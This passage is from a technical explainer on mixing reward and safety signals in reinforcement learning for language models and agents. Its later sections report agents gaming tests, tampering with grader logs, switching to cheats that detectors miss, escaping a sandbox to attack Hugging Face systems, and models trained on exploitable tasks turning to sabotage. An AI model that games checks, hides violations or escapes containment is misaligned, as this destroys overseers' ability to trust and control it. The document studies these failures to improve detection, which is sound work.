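The first two columns of percentages are for real scenes. Adaptive multipliers clearly beat both the fixed weights and the gate built into the overall score, which gives no reward after a violation and so provides little guidance. Normalising the rewards before mixing them also beat mixing them first. In the mixed-first version, the weight on staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the car still missed the target and kept gaining progress reward, probably partly because only the progress reward varied in some groups.

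However, no method met all the limits on the test scenes. Even with the best GRPO version, the car left the drivable area in 7.2% of the real scenes and 17.0% of the synthetic ones, against a limit of 1%. PPO with adaptive multipliers had fewer collisions and did better overall in the synthetic scenes, but it needs a critic, and the car made less progress along the route.

In the third experiment, three Qwen models solved school maths problems. The main reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer. The table shows the share of test problems answered correctly.

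| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with adaptive multipliers | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, mixing first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| Required correctness in training | 75% | 90% | 95% |

The largest model wrote 127 tokens per answer with GDPO and 257 with constrained GRPO, so the correctness constraint prevented it from giving up accuracy to write shorter answers. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met all the requirements on the training problems. On the test problems, correctness was 4 to 10 percentage points below the requirement with the version of constrained GRPO that normalises first, 11 to 22 points below with the version that mixes first, and 6 to 26 points below with PPO. Enforcing a limit in training therefore does not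 guarantee that a model will meet it on new tasks, even ones that closely resemble the training tasks.

Girgis and colleagues also warn that if a limit is impossible to meet, its multiplier keeps rising. Because the weights add up to 1, the reward and the other constraints then lose influence. For this reason, they chose lower correctness requirements for the smaller models.

### Robot policies and tool-using agents

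*SafeDojo* (2026) applies separately normalised advantages and an adaptive multiplier to robot arms. The policy trains inside a world model, a network that predicts video of the results of the robot's actions. One classifier estimates task success from the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle. The cost is the average of the 16 highest collision probabilities in a rollout, and its limit is 0.2.

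The robot completed 53.25% of the simulated training tasks without a collision, compared with 45.00% for the best competing method. With obstacles in new positions, the difference almost disappeared (49.62% against 49.50%). On one task, replacing the adaptive multiplier with a fixed one lowered safe success from 48% to 46%, while total success rose from 60% to 68%. The multiplier's starting value mattered more, with safe success at 58% for a value of 0.2 and 26% for 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, which left little time for the multiplier to adapt.

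There is still little direct evidence for LLM agents. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used constrained GRPO to train clinical agents that question a simulated patient, order tests, and either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. They set separate limits on missed and unnecessary referrals, so an agent couldn't satisfy both by referring everyone. The method did better than unconstrained reinforcement learning, but Chen and colleagues judged the remaining rate of safety failures far from clinically acceptable.

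*CAPO* (2026) uses adaptive multipliers, which start at 1 and can't exceed 10, to limit excess tool calls and requests for human help. It trains a second model to rewrite the agent's instructions and leaves the agent unchanged. These limits target inefficiency rather than harm, and a strict limit on requests for help could discourage an agent from asking before a risky deletion. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) derives a similar algorithm for safety constraints, but its experiments don't test it.

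### Objections and possible replies

A limit on the average violation rate allows harm to be concentrated in a few tasks or customers. Separate limits for each kind of task, each with its own multiplier, reduce this problem, but they require enough rollouts of each kind to measure its violation rate. Getting enough rollouts is difficult for rare but dangerous tasks.

Other methods make the constraint stricter. Du and colleagues start with a limit on every response but relax it to an average because the stricter problem is hard to solve with neural networks. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) keeps limits on individual examples, such as a minimum probability of refusal for every unsafe prompt, and also studies when a model should call a tool, ask a question or report that a tool is missing. It uses supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. For control tasks, Zhang and colleagues use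 a multiplier network to replace the single λ with one that depends on the state. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF: HC-RLHF is meant to provide a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. None of these constraints can cover situations absent from the training data.

The second objection is that the method limits only the measured cost, which can differ from the true cost. If a detector catches only half of all deletions and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%. A fixed penalty depends on the same detector, but an adaptive penalty also changes in response to the detector's errors. When the agent switches to violations that the detector misses, the measured rate falls and so does λ. When false alarms alone exceed the limit, λ keeps rising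 and increasingly punishes legitimate work. A cap on λ limits the second problem, and regular audits of a sample of rollouts can reveal both. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that its predicted cost of 0.101, though below the limit of 0.2, does not establish that the real robot meets its safety constraint.

Finally, the agent keeps breaking the rule while λ is still rising. In the disk example with 64 rollouts per update, it would delete backups in 128 rollouts before training began to discourage this. Training on disposable copies of a server avoids the damage, as practising in a world model does for robots. A filter can also block deletions, provided that attempted deletions still count as violations. Starting with λ at 2 would discourage deletion from the first update, but the designer would have to choose a good starting value, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. *Certifiable Safe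 RLHF* (2025) argues for keeping the penalty fixed throughout training. This is reasonable when the acceptable range for λ is wide and the developer can test several values, but the penalty won't adjust automatically if violations become more rewarding later in training.

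## Using different rewards for different tasks

The methods described so far give each rollout several scores and combine them. Developers of large models often use a simpler arrangement, in which each kind of task has its own reward. The reward might come from tests for a coding task, a reward model for a request for advice, and a safety score for a dangerous request. Developers don't add these rewards together, so the rewards interact only through the model's parameters, which every task updates.

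Under this arrangement, the disk task might have only the verifiable reward v, while the safety cost applies to other tasks. The developer no longer has to choose a penalty weight, but the disk task's reward doesn't penalize the deletion.

### Assigning a signal to each task

Before training, the developer labels each task by type and chooses a scorer for each type. At every step, the trainer draws tasks in chosen proportions, runs a group of rollouts for each task, scores the group with that task's scorer and computes the advantages. It then averages the updates over all groups. The developer can also train in stages and change the proportions between stages.

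Using different rewards for different tasks avoids having to compare their scales. All the rollouts in a group have the same scorer, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a reward model with scores up to 30 produces advantages of the same size as a checker that outputs 0 or 1. The developer can also use each scorer only on the tasks where it is reliable.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, is an influential example. On maths, coding and logic problems, the model earns rule-based rewards for a correct answer and the right format. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for these problems because it had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training. General requests come from either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, each with its own reward model to score the responses. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs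 and scores only the final summary. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and scores the whole response, including the reasoning.

The report gives the total reward as

R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language.

The formula gives its terms equal weight, but only one of the first two applies to any rollout because each prompt is either a reasoning problem or a general request. R_language, the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, is added in both cases. The total reward therefore doesn't penalize harm in responses to helpfulness prompts or credit usefulness in responses to safety prompts.

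DeepSeek also introduced its rewards in stages. The first round of reinforcement learning used only rule-based rewards. The second round lasted 1,700 steps and included general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training against the reward models could lead to reward hacking. In their survey of post-training, Wang and colleagues argue that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

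### Sampling shares as hidden weights

If pₖ is the share of tasks of type k and gₖ the average update from one group of that type, the combined update is

g = Σₖ pₖgₖ.

The shares therefore act as weights, even though they aren't part of the reward. Suppose a model often deletes folders without inspecting them. This habit saves steps in coding tasks, so each group of coding rollouts strengthens it by 1 unit on average, while each group of safety rollouts weakens it by 6 units. With 90 coding tasks and 10 safety tasks in a batch, the net effect is 90 − 60 = +30, and the habit grows. With 80 coding tasks and 20 safety tasks, the net effect is 80 − 120 = −40, and the habit fades. The two effects balance when safety tasks make up one seventh of the batch. Doubling the safety rewards instead of the share of safety tasks would have changed nothing, because GRPO's normalization cancels the factor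 of two.

Each task's share of the prompts also depends on how training is divided into stages. If a quarter of the prompts in the last 400 steps of DeepSeek-R1's second round had been safety prompts, they would have made up about 6% of all prompts in that round.

A task type's share of the training mix can differ from its share of the influence on the model, because a group of responses that all receive the same reward does not change the policy. Suppose 10% of groups come from safety tasks and 90% from coding tasks. If rewards differ within a quarter of the safety groups and three quarters of the coding groups, safety tasks provide only 3.6% of the groups that change the policy.

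*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a scheduler that corrects for this. The scheduler sets a target number of usable groups for each source, then divides it by the fraction of that source's groups that are usable to get the number to run. For example, a source with a 4% share of MiMo's 1,568 prompts per step must supply 63 usable groups. If a quarter of its groups are usable, the trainer must run about 250. Without this correction, safety tasks lose influence as the model learns to pass them. However, the correction requires running more safety groups for each usable one, and a growing share of the usable groups may come from a detector's false alarms, since a model that never breaks the rule produces no other differences in the safety score.

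The speed and length of rollouts also affect how much each task influences training. Across 25 of MiMo's data sources, the average number of tokens per rollout varied by a factor of 90 and the average duration by a factor of 66. A trainer that filled each batch with whichever rollouts finished first would favour quick tasks. Averaging the update over all tokens gives long tasks more influence. If 20% of rollouts are refusals of 1,000 tokens and the rest are coding rollouts of 100,000 tokens, the refusals contribute about 0.25% of the tokens. MiMo instead averages within each prompt first, so every prompt counts equally.

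### Merging specialists by distillation

Some developers train a separate specialist model for each domain and combine them afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced the mixed reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's previous model with this approach. Rules or tests score the tasks that are easy to verify. On other tasks, the policy grades its own rollouts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning also trains its grading. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with few human labels, but a policy that overlooks a kind of harm when it acts may also overlook it when it grades.

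More than ten specialists then become teachers for one student model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the rollouts and the teachers supply the training signal. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from Zhipu AI, replaces the advantage of each token with

A = log( π_teacher / π_student ),

where the two values are the probabilities that the models assign to the token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. The original rewards no longer appear, so the student learns caution at this stage only from teachers that are themselves cautious.

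According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), MiMo-V2.5 combined distillation with a weighted advantage from outcome rewards, so that the student could surpass its teachers. One teacher was a frozen copy of the student, which limited drift on prompts where the other teachers would have pushed the student into unfamiliar behaviour.

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies the choices that remain: which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets, and what happens when teachers disagree. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), which has four teachers, each rollout goes only to the teacher for its task category. DeepSeek-V4's formula instead minimises a weighted sum of the student's divergences from all the teachers,

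Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(π_student ‖ πᵢ).

These methods can give very different results. Suppose that, with the disk nearly full, a coding specialist would delete the backups with probability 0.9 and a safety specialist with probability 0.01. Sending the task to the coding specialist teaches the student to delete them 90% of the time. With equal weights, the student that minimises the sum gives each option a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. Its probability of deleting the backups is then 23%, well below the ordinary average of 45.5%, because this divergence heavily penalises the student for actions to which one teacher gives a very low probability. DeepSeek describes its student as learning mainly from the expert relevant to each task, which in practice is closer to Micius-Flash's method. DeepSeek sets the weights by the experts' relative importance but doesn't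 report the values.

### Published training pipelines

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained an open-weight model on verifiable rewards in many environments at once, then on software engineering, and finally by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model of people's preferences. Software engineering has its own stage mainly because its rollouts are slow and would delay those for other tasks.

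*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes second-hand the reward for the orchestrator in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which divides work among copies of an agent. The reward adds two weighted bonuses to the task outcome, one for genuine speed-up and one for sub-agents that finish their work. Both weights shrink to zero during training, so that the final policy is optimized only for the task outcome.

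| Model | Signals | How they are merged |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and tests, or rubric grades from the model itself | Separate specialists, then distillation |
| *GLM-5* | Binary rewards for reasoning and verifiable environments for agents, then rules and two kinds of reward model for general requests | Successive stages, then distillation from earlier versions |
| Kimi K2.5 | Task outcome, speed-up and completion by sub-agents | Weighted sum with bonuses that fade out |
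| *MiMo-V2.6* | Tests, rubric checks, quality comparisons and a zero for confirmed cheating | Combined within some rollouts, fixed shares across tasks, then distillation |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Verifiable rewards, then human preferences | Joint training, then two separate stages |

The published descriptions leave out some important details. GLM-5 mixes its teachers' prompts in "appropriate proportions" but doesn't say what the proportions are. Its general stage combines rules, reward models that output a number, and language-model judges. Rules are precise but narrow, the reward models are consistent but easier to hack, and the judges are harder to hack but noisier. GLM-5 calls basic correctness a prerequisite for the other goals, but its description of the stage gives no formula that enforces this priority. The account of Kimi's reward notes that too little has been published about the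 optimiser, data and experiments for others to reproduce the method.

MiMo-V2.6's training tasks are 68% coding, 13% design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% context following. These shares add up to 100%, and none is labelled as refusal or harmlessness. Xiaomi may have taught these in other stages, as it countered reward hacking partly by training on corrected examples before reinforcement learning began. The cybersecurity tasks add offensive skill because they reward the agent for triggering a specified bug in a program.

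### Joint training or separate stages

Developers disagree about whether to train on all tasks together. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) states that joint training is more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages, and that staged training often weakens some abilities. Its supporting graph shows benchmark scores rising steadily during one joint run but includes no staged run for comparison. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on a mix of mathematics, science, code and tool-assisted reasoning in roughly equal shares, and reports stable gains in all four. It ran the later stages one after another, then added distillation at the end because sequential training can erode earlier skills.

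DeepSeek prefers distillation partly because mixed reinforcement learning and merging specialists' weights both often degrade performance. *K2-Horizon* (2026), however, describes a team that trained specialists and merged their weights. The team did this because separate training was easier to organise and avoided the work of stabilising mixed training, so the choice is weak evidence about which method produces the better model.

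The order of stages also varies. Nemotron 3 Super's training ends with RLHF, while *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a smaller Nvidia model that goes through RLHF before several stages of agent training. Training in one simulated tool environment raised the smaller model's score on 500 public tasks from 48 to 56. Further training kept improving partial coverage of the tasks but not the official score, which counts only results above a threshold. The last stage can overwrite earlier habits, so the model could lose some of what it learned from preference rewards if agent training comes last, or some of its agent skills if preference training does. Testing this would require training the same model on the same tasks in both orders and measuring harm as well as success.

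### Safe behaviour confined to safety tasks

In the sampling example, the share of safety tasks affected the agent's habit because the agent behaved the same way in both kinds of task. A capable model can often tell the two kinds apart. If it always can, the policy that maximises the combined objective maximises each reward separately on its own tasks, so the shares no longer affect which policy is best. The agent can then learn to inspect folders in safety tasks and delete them without looking in coding tasks, whether coding makes up 90% of the batch or 80%.

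For the disk agent, this could mean refusing a user's request to destroy customers' backups but destroying them anyway when the disk is full. Neither reward would penalise this. In Anthropic's 2025 study, covered in the next section, a model trained on exploitable coding tasks showed a similar split, behaving well in chat but misbehaving in agent tasks.

Real models share much of their processing between tasks, so some caution should carry over from one task to another. *MiMo-V2.6* offers evidence that skills carry over. Xiaomi trained a model to code with four harnesses (the software that supplies an agent's tools and instructions) and tested it with three others. Its average success rate with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%. But success earned a reward in every harness, whereas caution in an ordinary task may earn nothing or even make the agent fail. The result is therefore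 little evidence about whether caution would carry over. Models have more difficulty treating safety tasks separately when those tasks use the same tools and settings as ordinary work. MOSAIC, described in a later section, teaches refusal during tool use.

### Safety signals within ordinary tasks

A more direct remedy is to score safety in the tasks where the agent is also rewarded for success, which again means combining rewards within a rollout. MiMo's general tool-use tasks include checks for unintended changes to unrelated files or databases. For some coding tasks that the agent usually solves, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two rubric scores, one for the solution and one for the agent's behaviour. Failed rollouts still earn zero, but successful ones can earn different amounts.

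On most other coding tasks, a grading agent compares all the rollouts in a group and gives each success a quality factor f between 0 and 1. The trainer multiplies the successful rollouts' advantages by these factors, then scales them up to keep their total the same. MiMo doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two disk rollouts that passed would start with advantages of +0.5 and the two that failed with −0.5. If the grader gave the deletion a factor of 0.1 and the safe success a factor of 1, their advantages would become +0.09 and +0.91. Training would barely reinforce the deletion, but would still favour it over giving up. A successful rollout keeps a positive advantage however low its factor, unless the grader confirms that it relied on a leaked or external answer, which sets its reward to zero.

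Xiaomi compared training with and without this grader on coding tasks. Without it, rollouts quickly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, while the model trained with it kept improving through step 52. Separate audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Models trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. This supports the worry that models will pursue test results single-mindedly. However, the comparison averaged the update over tokens. Xiaomi's final run averaged it by prompt to restrain length, so the grader may matter less for length in that run. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of training the larger model.

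The comparison removed only the learned quality score. Fully testing the three signals would mean training one tool-using agent with a task check, a plan score and a safety cost, then removing each in turn and measuring success and harm on the same ordinary tasks.

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a reward that merges success and safety for tool use. A clean rollout earns the share of required criteria that it meets, with a deduction for forbidden content. If the agent breaks a rule about the state of the environment or causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

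R = 0.25m − 0.25,

where m is apparently the same share of criteria. An attempt to reach the environment's backend or to inject instructions earns −0.25, however much of the task the agent completed.

A violating rollout can therefore earn at most 0. If freeing the disk is the only criterion, deleting the backups earns the same reward as giving up, and both get an advantage of −0.58 in the four-rollout example. The rule also leaves an incentive to take risks. An agent that deletes a folder without inspecting it earns 1 if the folder holds no backups and 0 if it does, so its expected reward is higher than for giving up unless the folder is certain to hold backups. Even if a safe method succeeds in 60% of rollouts, deleting the uninspected folder has a higher expected reward when the chance that it holds backups is below 40%.

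The same training run also penalizes single turns. Later in training, if the agent ignores a notice that its context is running out and it should finish, the advantage of that turn becomes min(A, 0) − 0.2, where A is the advantage it would otherwise get. This discourages the turn even if the rollout succeeds. A trainer could treat a deletion command in the disk task the same way, discouraging the command while still rewarding the sound steps before it.

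## Rule-breaking that the penalty does not catch

A penalty affects only the violations that a detector records, so how large it must be depends on how often the detector works.

### When cheating pays

Suppose the disk agent can't free enough space by honest means, so an honest attempt earns 0. It can cheat by deleting the backups, which passes the disk check and earns 1 unless a detector catches it. Let p be the probability of detection, and suppose that a caught agent loses the task reward and earns −λ. The expected reward for cheating is

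(1 − p) − pλ,

which is greater than 0 whenever

λ < (1 − p) / p.

If a detector catches 90% of violations, any penalty λ above 0.11 makes cheating score worse on average than failing honestly. If it catches 10%, λ must exceed 9. If caught cheating scores the same as an honest failure, λ is 0 and cheating scores better on average at any detection rate below 100%. The weighted sum v − λc is more lenient because a caught agent keeps its task reward v, so both thresholds rise by 1, to 1.11 and 10.

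Often the agent has some chance of succeeding honestly. If honest work succeeds with probability s, cheating has the higher expected reward whenever

λ < (1 − p − s) / p.

The table shows the penalty above which honest work earns more.

| Detection rate | Honest work never succeeds | Succeeds in 5% of attempts | Succeeds in 60% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.06 | None needed |
| 50% | 1 | 0.9 | None needed |
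| 10% | 9 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 1% | 99 | 94 | 39 |

Without any extra penalty, honest work earns more reward than cheating only if the detection rate p is above 1 − s, where s is the agent's success rate when it works honestly. A task that the agent solves 60% of the time needs a detection rate above 40%, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs a rate above 95%. Cheating therefore has the largest advantage over honest work on the hardest tasks, including faulty tasks that nobody could solve as written.

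False alarms raise the required penalty. If the detector also flags a share f of honest failures, those failures also earn −λ, and the penalty must exceed (1 − p)/(p − f). For p = 10% and f = 5%, that threshold is 18, compared with 9 without false alarms. If the detector flags honest failures as often as cheating, no penalty is large enough.

A larger penalty also increases the reward for avoiding detection. The expected reward for cheating is 1 − p(1 + λ), so cutting the detection rate by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 when λ is 0 and 1.0 when λ is 9. Suppose the disk agent can delete the backups with a delete command, which the detector catches 90% of the time, or with a clean-up script, which it catches 10% of the time. At λ = 2, the expected reward is −1.7 for the command and +0.7 for the script. An agent that switches from the command to the script reduces its recorded violations by a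 factor of nine while deleting just as many backups.

### Missed violations in GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes these thresholds, as it does for risky actions. If one rollout in a group of four cheats and the others fail without cheating, the average update makes cheating more likely whenever the detection rate is below 50%, however large the penalty is.

If caught cheating scores 0, all four rewards in these groups are equal whenever the cheating is detected, so the policy doesn't change. With a detection rate of 90%, nine out of ten such groups leave the policy unchanged, and the tenth reinforces cheating at full strength.

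When a group includes an honest success, training discourages caught cheating as much as honest failure. Scoring caught cheating as failure can therefore be adequate for tasks that the agent often solves, but it gives no protection on tasks that the agent never solves.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

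Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors argue that the test's scoring gave agents no extra penalty for trying to cheat. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. Financiarul, a Romanian news site, summarises their analysis from an article in Fortune.

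This is the case where λ is 0, and some of the evidence fits it. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. If an agent can't pass a task honestly, any chance of passing by other means raises the agent's expected score. But the same pattern has a simpler explanation. Agents that can't solve a task work on it for longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and find the board.

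A more serious problem for Knox's explanation is that the scorer apparently didn't check for cheating. According to METR, the agents wrongly believed that it would check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, and they put much of their effort into defeating this check. They had some reason to believe this. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that the benchmark's creators had expected models to look for shortcuts and built in a way to detect them. But the newsletter EHO Musings quotes a statement, apparently from OpenAI, that the company's internal version of the grader, unlike the public one, lacked the check.

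The scorer's actual detection rate was therefore zero, so it would never have applied an extra penalty for caught cheating. Scoring caught cheating the same as failure could have influenced the agents only through their expectations. An agent that expected this scoring would have nothing to lose by cheating and something to gain from hiding it. But this doesn't explain why, as METR found, some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. An agent maximising its own expected score would have no reason to do that.

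OpenAI says the agents were searching for solutions online, whereas METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked.

### Whether the scores trained the model

Rewards change a policy only if they are used in training. OpenAI describes the July runs as capability evaluations, and its report doesn't mention training on their scores. We therefore can't assume that the benchmark's scoring rule taught the agents anything. At most, it affected how they acted in a setting where they already knew how to cheat.

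Earlier training did reward cheating. In one task, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the setup to get the original, copied it and earned a positive reward. In another, the agent had to set a post on a test website to a particular time, although the interface didn't allow this. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI's later reviews of the models' reasoning found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that unauthorised probing had increased over part of at least one of them.

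OpenAI found these cases by re-examining old rollouts with better methods. The checks used during training had missed them, so these violations had a recorded cost of 0. Most of the cheating was less dramatic, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history, and OpenAI points out that designers sometimes want a clever shortcut. Designers therefore need to define which shortcuts are violations before a detector can reliably catch them.

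The models also tried to hide cheating from automated graders by tampering with their outputs and message logs. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the tool-use records that its graders and monitors rely on, and OpenAI found little sign that the models tried to mislead human reviewers.

The models' behavior depended on more than rewards. In preliminary tests after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during the benchmark fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial coding product. This suggests that instructions can suppress much of a learned habit, at least in the settings OpenAI tested, though the habit may remain.

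### Penalties and screening in a small model

Nobody can repeat the training behind the incident with a different penalty, but a small experiment from December 2025 compared several remedies under controlled conditions. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but not that it could define this function itself and so replace the real tests.

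Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of its answers. In every training run, it had learned to do so after 80 to 100 steps. On evaluation problems with the loophole, the trained model wrote a wrong solution that passed only its own tests 79% of the time. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. The evaluation varied the name of the test function, so the model had learned more than one fixed phrase.

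The researchers then added monitors that flagged suspected hacking, and used the flags to penalize or screen out answers. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer. Screening removed the flagged answers from the group, so they had no effect on the update. One monitor used the real tests and made no errors. The researchers also flipped some of its verdicts at random to imitate less accurate monitors. In addition, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

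| Remedy | Monitor | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| Penalty | Error-free | About 0% |
| Screening | Error-free | 0.9% |
| Penalty | 90% accurate | 15% |
| Penalty | Probe, 80% accurate during training | 0% |

With the error-free monitor, both remedies also produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who offer only tentative explanations.

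A little hacking returned under screening, even though the monitor caught every case. The GRPO formula may explain why. Suppose a group contains a correct answer that also replaces the tests, a wrong answer that replaces them, and two ordinary failures. With the penalty, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, which reinforces everything in it, including replacing the tests. The flagged answer scores 0 and gets an advantage of −0.58, which partly counteracts that reinforcement. With screening, the correct answer gets +1.41 and the flagged one gets no advantage, so no update discourages replacing the tests. In the experiment, attempts to replace the tests did persist and grow under screening.

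Since the penalty only cancelled the reward, a flagged hack scored about the same as a failure. This is the λ = 0 case again, and it worked because the monitor caught every hack and the model could solve some problems honestly. Monitor errors quickly weaken the penalty. If the monitor is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, a hack scores 0.1 on average, while an honest attempt scores s − 0.1 because one attempt in ten loses a point to a false alarm. Hacking then scores higher on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. With a monitor that is wrong 30% of the time, that threshold rises to 60%. This may be why some hacking remained with the 90% accurate monitor, although the model learned to hack in only one of the three runs, and the 15% is an average over all three.

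The probe did better despite its lower accuracy. The researchers suggest that it may recognise early signs of hacking. Alternatively, its errors may have been mostly false alarms, with few misses, which would lower its accuracy but still deter hacking well. When the same probe was used for screening instead of as a penalty, one run learned to hack.

Penalties from inaccurate monitors reduced hacking more than screening did, but they also harmed the model's programming ability more. When a monitor wrongly flags a good answer, screening discards it, whereas a penalty can teach the model to avoid such answers.

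A language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was the least dependable monitor. It identified hacks with 67% accuracy on test examples but only about 50% during training. In some cases, the trained model also learned to exploit a monitor's flaws. Testing a monitor before training can therefore overestimate its accuracy during training, because training changes the behaviour the monitor has to recognise.

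The experiment covers one small model with one loophole and three runs per setting. The model wrote single answers and used no tools, so the ranking of the remedies may not hold for agents with many ways to cheat.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

So far, undetected violations have only led to more violations of the same kind. Two studies by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined whether they also cause other kinds of damage.

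In the first, from November 2025, Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, through additional training documents or in the prompt. It then trained the model on coding environments from its own production training, chosen because they could be exploited. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code. Safety training on ordinary chat requests corrected its behaviour in chat but not in agent tasks, as one would expect when separate tasks have separate rewards.

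Three remedies worked for Anthropic: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds an instruction that presents the unwanted behaviour as acceptable, then removes the instruction after training. For example, the trainer might tell the disk agent that the server is a disposable copy and that deleting anything is fine. The reward stays the same, and the agent may still learn to delete the backups. The aim is to keep it from also learning that it should break rules in general.

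The Qwen experiment also tested inoculation and found only modest protection, with large differences between runs and some loss of programming skill. This is compatible with Anthropic's main result, that cheating no longer spread to other misbehaviour even though the model still learned to cheat, because the Qwen experiment measured whether the model kept cheating after the instruction was removed. Inoculation is therefore less useful to a designer who mainly worries about the deletion itself than to one who worries about how the agent behaves in other tasks.

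Anthropic's second study, by Qi and colleagues (August 2026), bears more directly on the Hugging Face incident. According to Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), Anthropic trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes, which the model learned to exploit. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, the model then escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. Financiarul adds that in one exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

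Both studies make it more plausible that rewarded cheating in training contributed to what OpenAI's agents did in July. But Anthropic designed them to provoke the behaviour. In the first, Anthropic gave the model information about the cheats and trained it on environments chosen for their weaknesses. In the second, the loopholes were known in advance and the targets were simulated. The studies show that reward hacking can spread, but they don't measure how often it does in a normal training run, where exploitable tasks are a small share of the mix and developers fix many of them.

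### Whether the risk of detection deters an agent

The formula at the start of this section describes what training rewards, but a trained agent may not weigh the risk of being caught each time it acts. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents 20 small coding tasks with tests that contradicted the written specification. The agents that cheated almost always recognised the conflict in their reasoning, but only a third considered whether anyone would catch them. The experiment also showed that cheating and concealment can occur separately, so a detector that looks for signs of concealment would miss agents that cheat openly.

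High detection rates don't stop every agent either. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) describes a preprint by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which coding agents faced a defective test, were told not to circumvent it, and could report the problem instead. When a reviewing model rejected almost every improper solution, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rules. In a different experiment, 94% of agents broke them after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. The agents were not being trained during these experiments, so the rejections couldn't make cheating less likely in the way a penalty in training would.

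Cheating rates also differ widely between models. *CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, tests agents on ten categories of task. Its estimates of how likely each model is to cheat range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These figures depend on how the task is framed, which tools the agent has and how the grader behaves, so they are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for predicting what p or λ a particular training run needs.

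### Raising the detection rate

Better detection usually helps more than a larger penalty, because a low detection rate requires a very large penalty and GRPO may cancel out the penalty's size anyway. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that hard-code answers or edit test files. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden extra tests added very little. This judge appears to have performed much better than the one in the Qwen experiment, but that one had to evaluate a model whose behaviour was changing under training.

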